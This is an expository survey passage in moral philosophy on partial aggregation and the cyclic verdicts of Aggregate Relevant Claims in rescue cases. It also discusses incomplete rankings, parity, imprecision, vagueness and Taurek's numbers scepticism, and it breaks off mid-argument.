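# Partial aggregation as an incomplete ranking rather than a cycle

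## Partial aggregation and the cycle of verdicts it produces

Partial aggregation is a view in moral philosophy about whom to help when an agent cannot help everyone. When a few people face a grave harm and many others face a lesser one, it allows the agent to add up the lesser harms in some cases but not in others. Two judgments motivate the view. Many people think an agent should save a large enough number of people from paralysis rather than save one person from death. Many also think the agent should save one person from death rather than prevent any number of mild headaches.

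Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, calls partial aggregation "limited aggregation". Brown (2020), in *Is close enough good enough?*, surveys formal versions of it as the "Close Enough View", on which harms add up only when they are similar enough. Partial aggregation lies between two simpler positions. Full aggregation, of which utilitarianism is the best-known form, adds up benefits of every size, so enough headaches outweigh a death. Anti-aggregation always favours the person with the strongest claim to help, so one life outweighs any number of paralyses.

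Surveys suggest that the pair of judgments is common. Voorhoeve's *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015) reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students in London and subscribers to a philosophers' mailing list, on whether averting any number of cases of paraplegia, or any number of headaches, should take priority over saving one young adult's life. 63.9 per cent answered yes for paraplegia and no for headaches, 31.2 per cent answered no to both, and 4.1 per cent gave the utilitarian answer of yes to both. Voorhoeve warns that the survey probably attracted people with a prior interest in the topic. Kneer and Viehoff's *Partial Aggregation* reports three experiments, with 383 participants in all, that found the same judgments widespread among laypeople.

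Voorhoeve also cites a public controversy from 1990, when Oregon officials drew up a list of priorities for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor Americans. On grounds of cost-effectiveness, they ranked tooth capping above treatment for terminal appendicitis. The proposal caused outrage, as one would expect if most people shared the headache judgment. The philosopher Daniel Hausman instead attributes the outrage to compassion for people the policy would leave to die. Both explanations fit the episode, so it is weak evidence for any particular principle.

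### Claims, strength and relevance

Most of the recent debate starts from Aggregate Relevant Claims (ARC), a principle Voorhoeve (2014) introduced in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*. Everyone whose well-being is at stake in the choice has a claim, or moral demand for help. Claims compete when the agent cannot satisfy them together. A claim's strength depends on how much help would benefit its holder and how badly off she would be without it. A claim is relevant if and only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with. Under ARC, the agent should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

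Paralysis is close enough to death to be relevant to it, so the agent adds up the claims against paralysis, and enough of them outweigh a life. A headache is not close enough, so it has no weight against a death, and neither does any number of headaches. *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (Mann 2022) describes the headache claim as "disabled" in this comparison rather than outweighed, meaning that it has no force here at all, whereas an outweighed reason keeps its force but loses to a stronger one. A disabled reason may still have plenty of force in other contexts, and headaches may well count against the loss of a finger. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon defended earlier versions of the view in the 1990s, and the word "relevant" in this sense is Scanlon's.

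Voorhoeve defends ARC as a compromise between two ways of treating people as equals. One is to give equal weight to every claim of a given strength and add up all the claims. The other is to respect the separateness of each person's life by comparing claims one against one, in which case the strongest claim always wins. Under ARC, an agent may add claims as long as the result does not stray too far from the one-to-one comparisons. Voorhoeve sets this limit with a test of sympathy. A weaker claim is relevant if the person who has it could permissibly put her own interest before that of a stranger with a stronger claim, when she has as much concern for herself as morality permits. For example, someone facing paraplegia may spend his resources on his own cure even if a stranger needs them to survive a terminal illness, but he may not let the stranger die to spare himself a headache.

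John Halstead objects that this is jerry-rigged, since one can modify the two approaches in endlessly many ways until they agree with common judgments. Voorhoeve replies that the sympathy test draws on a distinction already present in the one-to-one approach, and that principles and judgments about cases can legitimately support each other. In Kneer and Viehoff's experiments, participants' views about when people may favour themselves did not significantly correlate with their views about which claims count when a third party decides. The popularity of the two judgments is therefore no evidence for Voorhoeve's explanation of them, though this does not refute him, since a justification need not describe anyone's psychology.

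### The three-group case

Mann (2026), in a summary of her doctoral thesis, credits the view with making our intuitions about competing claims coherent. For a choice between two groups, each with claims of a single strength, that seems fair. The trouble starts with a third group. Alastair Norcross and Derek Parfit raised the problem in the early 2000s, and Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve has not solved it. Mann's version of the case has three options, of which the agent can choose exactly one:

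- A: save one person from death.
- B: save 100 people from serious injury.
- C: save 1,000,000 people from headaches.

She assumes that headaches are relevant to serious injuries but not to death, and that serious injuries are relevant to death. She also assumes that 100 serious injuries outweigh one death and that 1,000 headaches outweigh one serious injury. For illustration, she gives claims against death, serious injury and a headache strengths of 100, 10 and 0.1 respectively. The pairwise comparisons are then as follows.

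| Choice | Relevant claims on each side | Verdict under ARC | Verdict if every claim counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 100 against 1,000 | B | B |
| B or C | 1,000 against 100,000 | C | C |
| A or C | 100 against 0 | A | C |

B beats A, because 100 serious injuries at strength 10 sum to 1,000, ten times the weight of the single life. C beats B, because headaches are relevant when weighed only against serious injuries, and a million headaches sum to 100,000. A beats C, because headaches are not relevant when weighed against a death, so they are not counted. The verdicts form a cycle, in which each option is strictly beaten by another.

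Neither full aggregation nor anti-aggregation produces this loop. Full aggregation ranks C above B and B above A, and anti-aggregation reverses that order. The loop arises because the same million claims have a total weight of 100,000 in one comparison and zero in another. Tomlin finds an ambiguity in the phrase "strongest competing claim", but it affects only groups with claims of mixed strength. Everyone within a group here has the same claim, so the result does not depend on that ambiguity.

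The evidence supports some of the links better than others. The survey that Voorhoeve reports covered death against paraplegia and death against headaches, which correspond to B over A and A over C. It did not cover whether enough headaches outweigh an intermediate harm, so C over B depends on Mann's assumption that headaches are relevant to serious injuries. Voorhoeve's sympathy test makes that assumption doubtful, because it is hard to see how someone could permissibly spare herself a mild headache and leave a stranger to a serious injury. If she could not, B beats C, and the ranking is B, then A, then C.

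Voorhoeve's own example has one death, a thousand cases of paraplegia and a billion severed fingers, and he assumes for the sake of argument that a finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to a life. Because losing a finger is closer in severity to paraplegia than a headache is, it is easy to accept that the billion fingers outweigh the thousand cases of paraplegia. But for the same reason, it is much less obvious that one life outweighs a billion fingers than that it outweighs a billion headaches.

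### Why a different threshold does not remove the loop

Perhaps the loop arises only because of where Mann set the threshold for relevance. She leaves open how strong a claim must be to count as relevant, so this report applies a simple rule to her numbers to show the effect of changing the threshold. If a claim must be at least one hundredth as strong as its strongest competitor to be relevant, the loop appears, because a headache is one hundredth as strong as a serious injury but only one thousandth as strong as a death.

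Under a stricter rule that requires one tenth, headaches no longer count against serious injuries, so B beats C. But the cycle returns if we add a fourth group of people with sprained ankles, at strength 1. Serious injuries are relevant to death, sprains to serious injuries, and headaches to sprains. With large enough groups, the injuries beat the death, the sprains beat the injuries, and the headaches beat the sprains, but the death beats the headaches. Three groups also produce a cycle if sprains replace the headaches, because enough sprains beat the injuries, enough injuries beat the death, and the death beats the sprains.

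Loosening the rule doesn't solve the problem. If a claim need only be one thousandth as strong as a competing claim to count against it, headaches count against death, and a million of them outweigh a life. This removes the original cycle, but also the judgment that made partial aggregation attractive. A new cycle can then form with a slighter harm, such as a passing itch at strength 0.01, which is relevant to serious injury but not to death. Cycles disappear for good only when every claim is relevant to every other, which is full aggregation.

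Building a cycle requires only a finite chain of claims that runs from headaches up to death, each relevant to the next. The first group contains one death, and each later group contains enough claims of the next weaker kind to outweigh the group before it, down to headaches. Each group therefore beats the one before it, but the death beats the headaches. Mann gives three ways to build such cases when the original trio fails to produce a cycle: weakening the claim in A, strengthening the claims in C, or inserting intermediate groups. Voorhoeve's rationale makes a chain hard to avoid, since a person may presumably favour herself over a stranger who has only slightly more to lose.

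Alec Walen has suggested that relevance is a matter of degree, so that a weaker claim's moral weight shrinks, and eventually reaches zero, as the gap in strength between it and the competing claim widens. Mann holds that her arguments apply equally to his model. The recipe still works there because it requires only that neighbouring claims have some weight against each other and that claims at the two ends have none.

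A break in the chain would stop the cycles. It would create a lexical cut-off, a point on the scale of harms such that no number of harms below it outweighs a single harm above it. Mann concedes that a view with such a cut-off might avoid cycles, but two nearly indistinguishable harms could then fall on either side of it, and no number of the slightly lesser harm would outweigh one case of the slightly greater. She doubts that this would still count as a relevance view, because claims were supposed to be relevant to each other when they are close in strength.

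### What a ranking requires

Philosophers and economists describe the fault in the loop with a few terms from the theory of choice, which build on the relation "at least as choiceworthy as". A ranking is *complete* if, for any two options, at least one is at least as choiceworthy as the other, so either one beats the other or they tie exactly. ARC is complete over pairs because it reduces each comparison to two sums, which are either equal or unequal. A ranking is *transitive* if, whenever X is at least as choiceworthy as Y and Y is at least as choiceworthy as Z, X is at least as choiceworthy as Z. It is *acyclic* if it contains no closed loop of strict wins.

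Every transitive ranking is acyclic, but some acyclic rankings are not transitive. Suppose someone keeps B over A and C over B but declines to rank A against C. This removes the cycle, but the ranking is still not transitive, because transitivity would require C to be at least as choiceworthy as A.

An option is *maximal* if no available alternative beats it. Any finite set of options with an acyclic ranking contains at least one. We can find one by starting with any option, moving to one that beats it, and repeating. Without cycles, this search must end. In the three-group case it never ends, so no option is maximal. If an agent may choose only maximal options, then none of her options is permissible. Amartya Sen distinguished maximal options from *best* ones, which are at least as choiceworthy as every alternative. Mann points out that the distinction makes no difference to the Relevance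 View, because its pairwise ranking is complete. The distinction matters when a ranking is incomplete, because an option can then be unbeaten without being at least as choiceworthy as every alternative.

The seriousness of the loop also depends on what the verdicts are about. Larry Temkin's version of partial aggregation concerns which outcomes are *better*, while Kamm, Scanlon and Voorhoeve make claims about whom an agent ought to save, or in Mann's vocabulary, which option is *more choiceworthy*. Tomlin thinks denying that "better than" is transitive is a significant drawback, but he thinks it matters much less whether "ought to be chosen over" is transitive, since even a utilitarian can face a loop there. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are possible candidates for a prize. Everyone else would be happiest if Ann won, then Ben, then Cara, but losing to Ann in particular would make Cara miserable.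 If the choice is between any two of them, a utilitarian should choose Ann over Ben, Ben over Cara, and Cara over Ann. The utilitarian can answer that giving Ann the prize is a different option when it hurts Cara. Tomlin thinks a defender of relevance may likewise say that rescuing people from headaches is a different option when someone else is dying.

Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-consequentialist Aggregation*, draws on Hausman for a related defence. Transitivity constrains preferences over a single set of alternatives, so a change of verdict when the set changes is arguably not intransitivity. The defence has some force against the charge of inconsistency, but it leaves an agent who faces A, B and C together without guidance, because it implies that the pairwise verdicts apply only to choices between two options.

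A defender of partial aggregation can accept the cycle and look for a further rule for choosing from it. Or she can give up completeness by withdrawing some of the strict verdicts and leaving those pairs unranked. In such a gap, neither option beats the other and they do not tie, whether because they are on a par, only imprecisely comparable or vaguely ranked. Withdrawing one verdict breaks the cycle, but given transitivity, any two of the three verdicts imply the reverse of the third. To leave the withdrawn pairs unranked in a transitive ranking, she can therefore keep at most one verdict. This means giving up at least one of B over A and A over C, which are instances of the two judgments that motivated partial aggregation.

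## Incompleteness, parity, imprecision and vagueness

Declining to rank two options is different from calling them a tie. Write X ≽ Y for "X is at least as choiceworthy as Y". If X ≽ Y holds but Y ≽ X does not, X is better than Y. If both hold, X and Y are equally good. If neither holds, there is a gap between them. ("Better" is short here for "more choiceworthy". Most of the philosophers below write about the value of things rather than about whom to save, but the logic is the same.)

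Terminology varies by author. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls any such pair "incommensurable" and reserves "incomparable" for pairs between which no positive relation of value holds. On this usage, two things can be incommensurable but still comparable.

Some relations clearly have gaps, meaning pairs that they leave unranked. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, imagine a society in which a person's standing depends only on the family tree. Ancestors stand higher than their descendants, and two people have equal standing only if they have the same ancestors. If two people are unrelated, neither stands higher than the other and they are not equal, and nothing about the case is vague. The example answers Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, who argue that comparatives in natural language never have gaps. But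 it shows only that a comparative could have gaps, so a separate argument is needed to show that "better" does.

### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument for incompleteness is the small-improvement argument, which Joseph Raz, Derek Parfit and others put forward in the 1980s. Andersson and Herlitz set it out in three premises in *Value Incommensurability*. They apply as follows to A and B in the three-group case, where A prevents one death, B prevents 100 serious injuries, and B+ saves the same 100 people as B and one more.

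1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
2. B+ is better than B.
3. B+ is not better than A.

Anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. If A and B were equally good, premise 2 would make B+ better than A, contradicting premise 3. So A and B are not equally good, and since premise 1 rules out the other two relations, there is a gap between them. If adding a 101st injury does not settle which option is better, the two were not equal before it was added. This insensitivity to sweetening is the mark of a gap. Raz added that some gaps may lack this mark because any improvement at all would close them.

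Few people would dispute premise 2. Premises 1 and 3 are more open to dispute, and a follower of Aggregate Relevant Claims must reject premise 1. On Mann's numbers, B is better, because ten injuries produce a tie and the eleventh breaks it. Someone who accepts the premises must doubt that the strengths of claims are that exact.

To illustrate the doubt with invented figures, suppose a reasonable person could treat one death as equal to any whole number of serious injuries from 50 to 200. Suppose also that one option is better than another only if it ranks higher at all 151 of these exchange rates.

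| Serious injuries averted | Rates at which they outweigh one death | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0 of 151 | Save the life |
| 100 | 50 of 151 | Gap |
| 101 | 51 of 151 | Gap |
| 190 | 140 of 151 | Gap |
| 201 | 151 of 151 | Avert the injuries |

Averting 101 injuries is better than averting 100 at every rate, yet the ranking has a gap between each of these options and saving the life. These gaps are not ties, because two options that tie with a third must tie with each other.

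Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, finds the argument compelling in the abstract but sees two objections to using it on real cases. The first is ignorance, since 100 serious injuries may be less bad than a death without anyone being able to know it. The second is vagueness. If it is merely unsettled whether B+ is better than A, then premise 3 is not true, and the argument no longer excludes a tie. One can consistently hold that B+ is definitely better than B while leaving it unsettled both whether A and B are equal and whether B+ is better than A. So people's reluctance about the 101st injury is evidence for a gap only if they judge that B+ is *not* better than A, rather than just hesitate over whether it is.

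### Incomparability and parity

Raz took a gap in a ranking to be a failure of comparison, where no positive relation holds between the two options. His example was a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.

In rescue cases, the account has the odd implication that comparison is possible at both ends of the scale but not in the middle. Everyone can compare one death with one serious injury, and anyone who accepts partial aggregation can compare one death with some very large number of serious injuries. The philosopher Ruth Chang uses this kind of oddity in her "chaining argument" for a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo through a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, from Michelangelo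 down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to that last sculptor. Chang holds that a small difference in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart is comparable to every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

The same series can be built with injuries, starting with one death against one injury and adding injured people one at a time. If a single extra injury never destroys comparability, 100 injuries are comparable to a death. If the small-improvement argument also works, averting the injuries is neither better nor worse than averting the death, nor equally good. The two must then stand in some further positive relation.

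An argument of this form looks much like the ancient paradox of the heap, in which one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, and so there are no heaps. Luke Elson objects that Chang's argument likewise gets its appeal from vagueness. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang replies that "comparable" could be vague only if one of its component relations, such as "better than", were vague too. She also claims the chaining premise only for selected cases. The reply does not help much with rescues, because "better than" does seem vague there. Nobody can name the number of serious injuries at which averting them becomes better than saving a life.

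It is also hard to say what parity is. Chang describes the difference between two items on a par as one that has a size but favours neither side, like the 345 air miles between London and Glasgow. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, finds the analogy seriously flawed, because distance is not something that London could have more of than Glasgow, whereas value is something that one option can have more of than another. He offers a definition in its place that uses only "better than". Say that one option falls *just short* of being better than another if it is not better, but everything better than it is also better than the other. Two options are on a par if neither is better and some third option is better than one of them and just short of being better than the other. (A mirror-image clause covers third options that are worse.)

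The invented exchange rates satisfy this definition. Averting 200 injuries is better than averting 100. It is not better than saving the life, because the two tie at the rate of 200 to one, but anything better than averting 200 injuries is better than saving the life at every rate. So saving the life and averting 100 injuries are on a par.

Carlson also gives a short proof that parity cannot be transitive. If X is on a par with Y, then Y is on a par with X, so transitivity would put X on a par with itself, which is absurd because everything is equal to itself. He takes no position on whether any two things are actually on a par. His definition makes parity less mysterious and weakens the case for treating it as a basic fourth relation, since it can be defined using only the ordinary ones.

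### Imprecision and permissible preferences

Parfit attributed gaps in a ranking to imprecision in the comparison itself. In his example, two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. The Second Poet is slightly better than the First, who is neither better nor worse than the Novelist, yet the Second Poet need not be better than the Novelist. Parfit denied that this imprecision came from vague concepts or missing knowledge, and held that someone who knew all the facts would still find the comparison imprecise.

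A natural way to model this is with a set of exchange rates that must all agree. Amartya Sen proposed a similar construction in 1973, in which one thing is definitely better than another if every reasonable ordering ranks it higher. We still have to explain why more than one rate is reasonable. Hájek and Rabinowicz's explanation is that some comparisons involve several criteria, where one option does better on some, the other does better on the rest, and nothing fixes their relative weights. In a rescue, the criteria could be how much the worst-off person stands to lose and how many people stand to lose something. Voorhoeve's principle combines the two by multiplying strength by number. Someone who believes in imprecision thinks other ways of combining them are just as defensible.

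Rabinowicz builds a more general model on the idea that a thing is good if it is fitting to favour it. It is permissible to rank the options in certain ways and impermissible to rank them in others. He then reads off every relation of value from the set of permissible rankings:

- X is better than Y if every permissible ranking places X above Y, so that one ought to prefer X.
- X and Y are equally good if every permissible ranking places them level.
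- X and Y are on a par if some permissible ranking places X above Y and another places Y above X.
- X and Y are incomparable if every permissible ranking leaves a gap between them, so that one ought neither to prefer either nor to be indifferent.

Suppose there are three permissible rankings of A, B and B+, from best to worst: B+, B, A; A, B+, B; and B+, A, B. All three place B+ above B, so B+ is better than B. They differ on whether A is above B and on whether A is above B+, so A is on a par with both. The small-improvement argument requires this pattern.

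A person can have four attitudes towards any pair of items: prefer the first, prefer the second, be indifferent, or have no settled attitude. At least one of the four must be permissible, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible combinations of permissible attitudes, and each counts as a distinct relation. In one of the odder relations, it is permissible to prefer X or to be indifferent, but not to prefer Y. X then seems at least as good as Y although it is neither better nor equal, so the usual definition of "at least as good as" needs amending on this model. Rabinowicz allows that some of the fifteen relations may have no real instances.

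In Rabinowicz's model, one thing is better than another when it ranks higher in every permissible preference ranking. Each of these rankings is transitive, so "better" is too. Rabinowicz concedes that the transitivity of "better" seems to be a truth about the concept, whereas he derives it from a requirement on preferences, and he does not know how to answer this objection. Larry Temkin, who thinks "better" is not transitive, would ask why permissible preferences must be transitive.

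A set of rankings contains more information than the fact that there is a gap. In the table of exchange rates, 100 injuries outweigh the death at about a third of the rates and 190 injuries at about 93 per cent of them. Both are gaps, but in the second case nearly all the permissible rankings agree. Hájek and Rabinowicz call such proportions degrees of commensurability, and they call X "almost better" than Y if X ranks higher in nearly all permissible rankings but not in every one. (Carlson uses the same phrase for a different relation, the one described above as falling just short of better.) On this reading the 101st injury has some effect, because it raises the number of rates at which the injuries outweigh the death from 50 to 51 out of 151, although the gap remains.

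Unlike "better", "almost better" is not transitive. Hájek and Rabinowicz illustrate this with four populations that spend their lives listening to music. The first is fairly small and listens to Bach. Each later one is much larger and listens to something worse: Strauss, then the saxophonist Kenny G, then the local army band. Everyone agrees that at some point music turns into muzak and that no increase in numbers makes up for that drop. On either side of that point, a larger audience does make up for slightly worse listening. People may reasonably disagree about where the point falls, which gives three permissible rankings.

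| Place | Line after Kenny G | Line after Strauss | Line after Bach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Kenny G | Strauss | Bach |
| 2nd | Strauss | Bach | Army band |
| 3rd | Bach | Army band | Kenny G |
| 4th | Army band | Kenny G | Strauss |

Two of the three rankings place Strauss above Bach, two place Kenny G above Strauss, and two place the army band above Kenny G. If two thirds is enough for "almost better", each population is almost better than the one before it. Yet all three rankings place Bach above the army band, so the first population is better than the last, not just almost better. This is possible because each ranking reverses a different one of the three steps.

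Two thirds is a weak reading of "almost", but the example can be extended to higher fractions. With n populations and n − 1 rankings of the same pattern, each population outranks its predecessor in (n − 2)/(n − 1) of the rankings. With 100 populations, each outranks its predecessor in 98 of the 99 rankings, yet all 99 place the first above the last. The method fails if the set of rankings is infinite and "almost" means that the dissenting rankings have no weight at all, because "almost better" is then transitive.

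Hájek and Rabinowicz designed this to block an argument of Parfit's, in which a series of apparent improvements leads from a population with excellent lives to a vast one with lives barely worth living. They think people mistake "almost better" for "better" along the way. That would explain why the errors all go in one direction, which Parfit's appeal to imprecision alone did not explain. The chain of cases from one death down to a mass of headaches has the same structure, though every complete ranking that reproduces it must contain a lexical cut-off.

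### Vagueness and the collapsing argument

John Broome and Elson think that apparent gaps are cases of vagueness. A vague word such as "bald" has clear cases and borderline ones. Broome uses an account of vagueness called supervaluationism, on which a vague word has many admissible sharpenings, each with an exact boundary, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. On every sharpening of "better", A is better than B, worse than B or exactly as good, but which of these holds differs between sharpenings. It is therefore definitely true that one of the three relations holds, but no particular one of them definitely holds. On this view the ranking is complete, so strictly speaking it has no gaps, but nothing settles what the ranking is.

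The formal model hardly changes if we treat the hard cases as vagueness. A vagueness theorist can read the 151 exchange rates as sharpenings of "better", while Rabinowicz would read them as permissible preferences. Hájek and Rabinowicz acknowledge that a vagueness theorist can take over their whole apparatus, replacing "almost better" with "almost definitely better". So the dispute is about what the set of orderings represents. Elson and Henrik Andersson argue that value words are vague anyway, so if vagueness explains the hard cases, we don't need a new relation.

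Broome has also argued for the stronger claim that vagueness rules out gaps. His argument depends on his "collapsing principle": if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. The thought is that if there is some case for ranking Y above X, and none for ranking X above Y, then Y is better.

To see how this threatens gaps, suppose there is definitely a gap between saving one life and averting 100 serious injuries. Somewhere above 100, the gap ends and averting the injuries becomes better. An exact cutoff is hard to believe, so suppose 200 is a borderline case, where it is unsettled whether averting the injuries is better or the gap continues.

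1. Saving the life is definitely not better than averting 100 injuries, because there is definitely a gap.
2. Averting 200 injuries is definitely better than averting 100.
3. So saving the life is definitely not better than averting 200 injuries. If it were better, it would also be better than averting 100.
4. It is not definite that averting 200 injuries fails to be better than saving the life, because 200 is a borderline case.
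5. By the collapsing principle, averting 200 injuries is definitely better than saving the life, which contradicts the assumption that 200 is borderline.

Either the gap has a perfectly sharp edge or there was no definite gap at 100. Broome concludes that there are no gaps, but Rabinowicz notes that this is slightly too strong, since the argument excludes only *definite* gaps.

Rabinowicz reports Erik Carlson's reply, a counterexample to the collapsing principle. Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect except that Alf has rhetorical skill and Beth has none. Suppose it is unsettled whether rhetorical skill makes someone a better philosopher, but it definitely doesn't make anyone worse. Then Beth is definitely not better than Alf, and it is unsettled whether Alf is better than Beth. The collapsing principle wrongly implies that Alf is definitely better.

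Broome doubted that whether a feature counts could be unsettled in this way, but a case of Elson's later changed his mind, as he explains in his chapter for Andersson and Herlitz. Elson likes to take his holidays in large countries, and beyond that he doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, and it is not definite that France is no better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better. But on a sharpening where France does not count as large, it only ties with Ireland, so it is not definitely better. Broome now accepts that the principle fails in some cases, but he regards Elson's example as contrived and thinks the principle is probably sound for ordinary comparisons.

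These counterexamples don't settle whether there are gaps. In both, the open question is whether one thing is better than the other or *equally good*. Carlson, and later Andersson and Herlitz, pointed out that a weaker principle survives them, on which Y is definitely either better than X or equally good, and that this principle also excludes gaps. Broome sees no independent reason to believe it. Rabinowicz gives a case where the open question is whether one thing is better or there is a gap. In his case, an extra person is added to the world at a level of well-being that may or may not be high enough to make the world better. Someone who already believes in gaps will find this natural, but Broome denies that there is a gap there, so the case gives him no reason to change his mind. The collapsing argument therefore no longer excludes gaps, but neither side has shown that they exist.

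Broome's remaining argument is that the case for helping the injured people seems to get steadily stronger as their number rises from 100 to 190. Vagueness in "better" easily explains this gradation, because the larger number is better on more of the sharpenings. Within a genuine gap, every number in the range seems to compare with the life in exactly the same way. Broome allows that a more elaborate theory could explain gradation differently, and Hájek and Rabinowicz's degrees of commensurability are the kind of addition such a theory could use. Chang objects that one cannot always arrange options such as careers in a series of steady improvements. One can arrange rescues in such a series by adding people.

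Chang has a more direct objection to the vagueness account. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, one can settle the matter by stipulating that he is. But stipulating that investment banking is a better career than interior design leaves open how the two careers compare. Defenders of vagueness reply that the remaining unease comes from high stakes, or from knowing that others would stipulate differently. Chang answers with the case of a teacher who must judge which of two children's finger paintings is more beautiful. Little depends on the judgment, yet a stipulation still does not answer the question. Her point is persuasive for a death against 100 injuries, since no one would think that redefining "better" had shown whom to save. It does not quite refute the vagueness account, because moral words might be vague in a way that people are not free to settle by stipulation.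 Chang thinks that vagueness of that sort would be a new phenomenon and would no longer explain why the cases are hard.

### What follows for a rescuer

Suppose a rescuer must choose between saving one person's life and saving 100 people from serious injury, and neither option is definitely better. If the two are simply incomparable, both are maximal, meaning that no available option is better. On the usual rule for incomplete rankings, she may choose any maximal option, so she may choose either. Adding one more person to the 100 would break a tie, but it would leave her just as free if the options are incomparable. Andersson and Herlitz report that Chang does not think being maximal is enough to make a choice rational.

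Chang holds that if the options are on a par, the rescuer can settle the matter by committing herself to one of them. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a student in occupied France must either stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French. By committing himself to his mother, he gives himself a new reason to stay. Chang also allows that people may drift into one option without committing to it. The proposal is attractive for choices about one's own life, but less so for a rescue, where the people left without help could fairly ask why the rescuer's personal commitments should decide what happens to them.

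On Rabinowicz's model, the rescuer may prefer either option and act on her preference, as long as her whole ranking is permissible. For example, if she ranks averting 100 injuries above saving the life, she must also rank averting 101 above it. By contrast, when two options are fully incomparable, she may neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them. Rabinowicz suggests a possible example from the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a concentration camp guard forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live. Arguably, neither preference nor indifference is permissible for her, but she still has to choose.

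If the case is one of vagueness, the rescuer's duty is unsettled, since she ought to save the life on some sharpenings and avert the injuries on others. In the simplest version of Broome's view, neither choice is definitely permissible, but permissibility comes in degrees, and helping the injured is more permissible when there are 190 of them than when there are 100. A vagueness theorist could instead adopt a more lenient rule, which Andersson and Herlitz trace to an earlier paper of Broome's, that permits any option that is best on at least one sharpening. The rescuer would then be as free in a single choice as if the options were incomparable.

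The accounts disagree more sharply about two choices taken together. Suppose that in one emergency the rescuer saves one life and leaves 150 people to be seriously injured, and that in another, otherwise similar one she saves 100 people from serious injury and leaves one person to die. On any sharpening, either 150 injuries outweigh a death, and she was wrong the first time, or they do not, and then 100 do not either, and she was wrong the second time. Broome's reasoning about the student, who faces two choices on successive days, therefore applies to the rescuer. She has definitely done something wrong, although there may be no answer to which choice was wrong. Chang would permit both choices, because she thinks hard cases exist to let people change direction, even when they end up with something worse than they could have had. On Rabinowicz's model, the rescuer could not permissibly hold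 both preferences at once, but as Broome points out, she might reconsider between the two emergencies and do nothing wrong.

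## Ties that a small extra claim does not break

Comparing one death with 100 serious injuries is hard partly because the losses differ in kind. In Frances Kamm's sore-throat case, the main losses are the same. A rescuer has enough medicine to save either Aaron or Betty from a fatal illness. If she saves Aaron, enough will be left to cure Alex's sore throat. In *Are there irrelevant utilities?*, Kamm (1998) asks when a rescuer should disregard such a small extra good. Several defenders of partial aggregation think a sore throat should not decide which of two people lives, so the rescuer should toss a coin.

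To see whether there is a gap here, add the option of saving Aaron and throwing the leftover medicine away. The small-improvement argument then needs three judgments:

1. Saving Aaron alone is neither better nor worse than saving Betty.
2. Saving Aaron and curing Alex is better than saving Aaron alone.
3. Saving Aaron and curing Alex is not better than saving Betty.

Few people would reject 1 or 2, since Aaron and Betty are both strangers and nobody gains if Alex stays ill. If 3 is also true, the verdicts are insensitive to sweetening, and saving Aaron is not exactly as good as saving Betty.

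Voorhoeve's ARC supports all three judgments. Alex's claim is irrelevant when it competes with Betty's claim to be saved from death, so each side has one claim against death and the sums are equal. When the rescuer chooses only between saving Aaron with the cure and saving him without it, Aaron's claim competes with nobody's, so nothing makes Alex's claim irrelevant and ARC favours including the cure. If equal sums mean that the options are equally choiceworthy, ARC is intransitive here even though there is no cycle. A defender could restore transitivity in this case by saying that equal sums show only that neither option is more choiceworthy than the other.

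It is less clear why there should be a gap. Uncertainty about exchange rates cannot explain it, because a death and a sore throat are worse than a death alone at any rate that gives the sore throat some weight. The gap would have to come from the fact that Aaron and Betty, whose claims are equal, are different people.

### Taurek on the one and the five

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) imagines owning a drug that six people need to survive. One of them needs all of it, and each of the other five needs only a fifth. Most people think he should save the five, but Taurek denies that he has to.

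Taurek supposes that the one is David, someone he knows and likes, and thinks he may give David the drug. If he had a duty to save the five, merely liking David could not cancel it, just as an army doctor could not withhold a drug from five soldiers to give it to a friend. Taurek also asks what David should do if he owned the drug. If someone told David that five deaths would be worse than one, David could reasonably ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death would be worse for him, and he would wrong nobody by keeping the drug.

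Taurek says that if all six were strangers, he would toss a coin to give each an even chance. *Save the Five* distinguishes "randomizing" followers of Taurek, who think the toss is a duty, from "simple" ones, who think the rescuer may just choose. Doggett, in *What Is Wrong with Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments against Taurek*, thinks Taurek did not regard the toss as a duty. Lang and Lawlor (2016), in *Numbers Scepticism, Equal Chances and Pluralism*, likewise argue that his position is weaker than a requirement of equal chances. The simple view fits an incomplete ranking better, because the usual rule for such rankings allows an agent to choose any unbeaten option without a toss.

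Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, shows why the permission cannot rest on the options being equally good if transitivity holds. He attributes two principles to Taurek. The first, Pareto, is that one option beats another if at least one person gains from it and nobody loses. The second, Tradeoffs, is that if two options spare separate groups the same harm and do not otherwise differ, neither is better, whatever the size of the groups.

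The argument from the sore-throat case also works when the sweetener is a life. Suppose Alex now has the fatal illness too. Aaron and Alex need half the drug each, and Betty needs all of it. By Tradeoffs, saving Betty is neither better nor worse than saving Aaron alone, and the same is true of saving Betty and saving both men. If the options in each pair were equally good, then by transitivity saving Aaron alone would be as good as saving both men. But by Pareto, saving both men is better.

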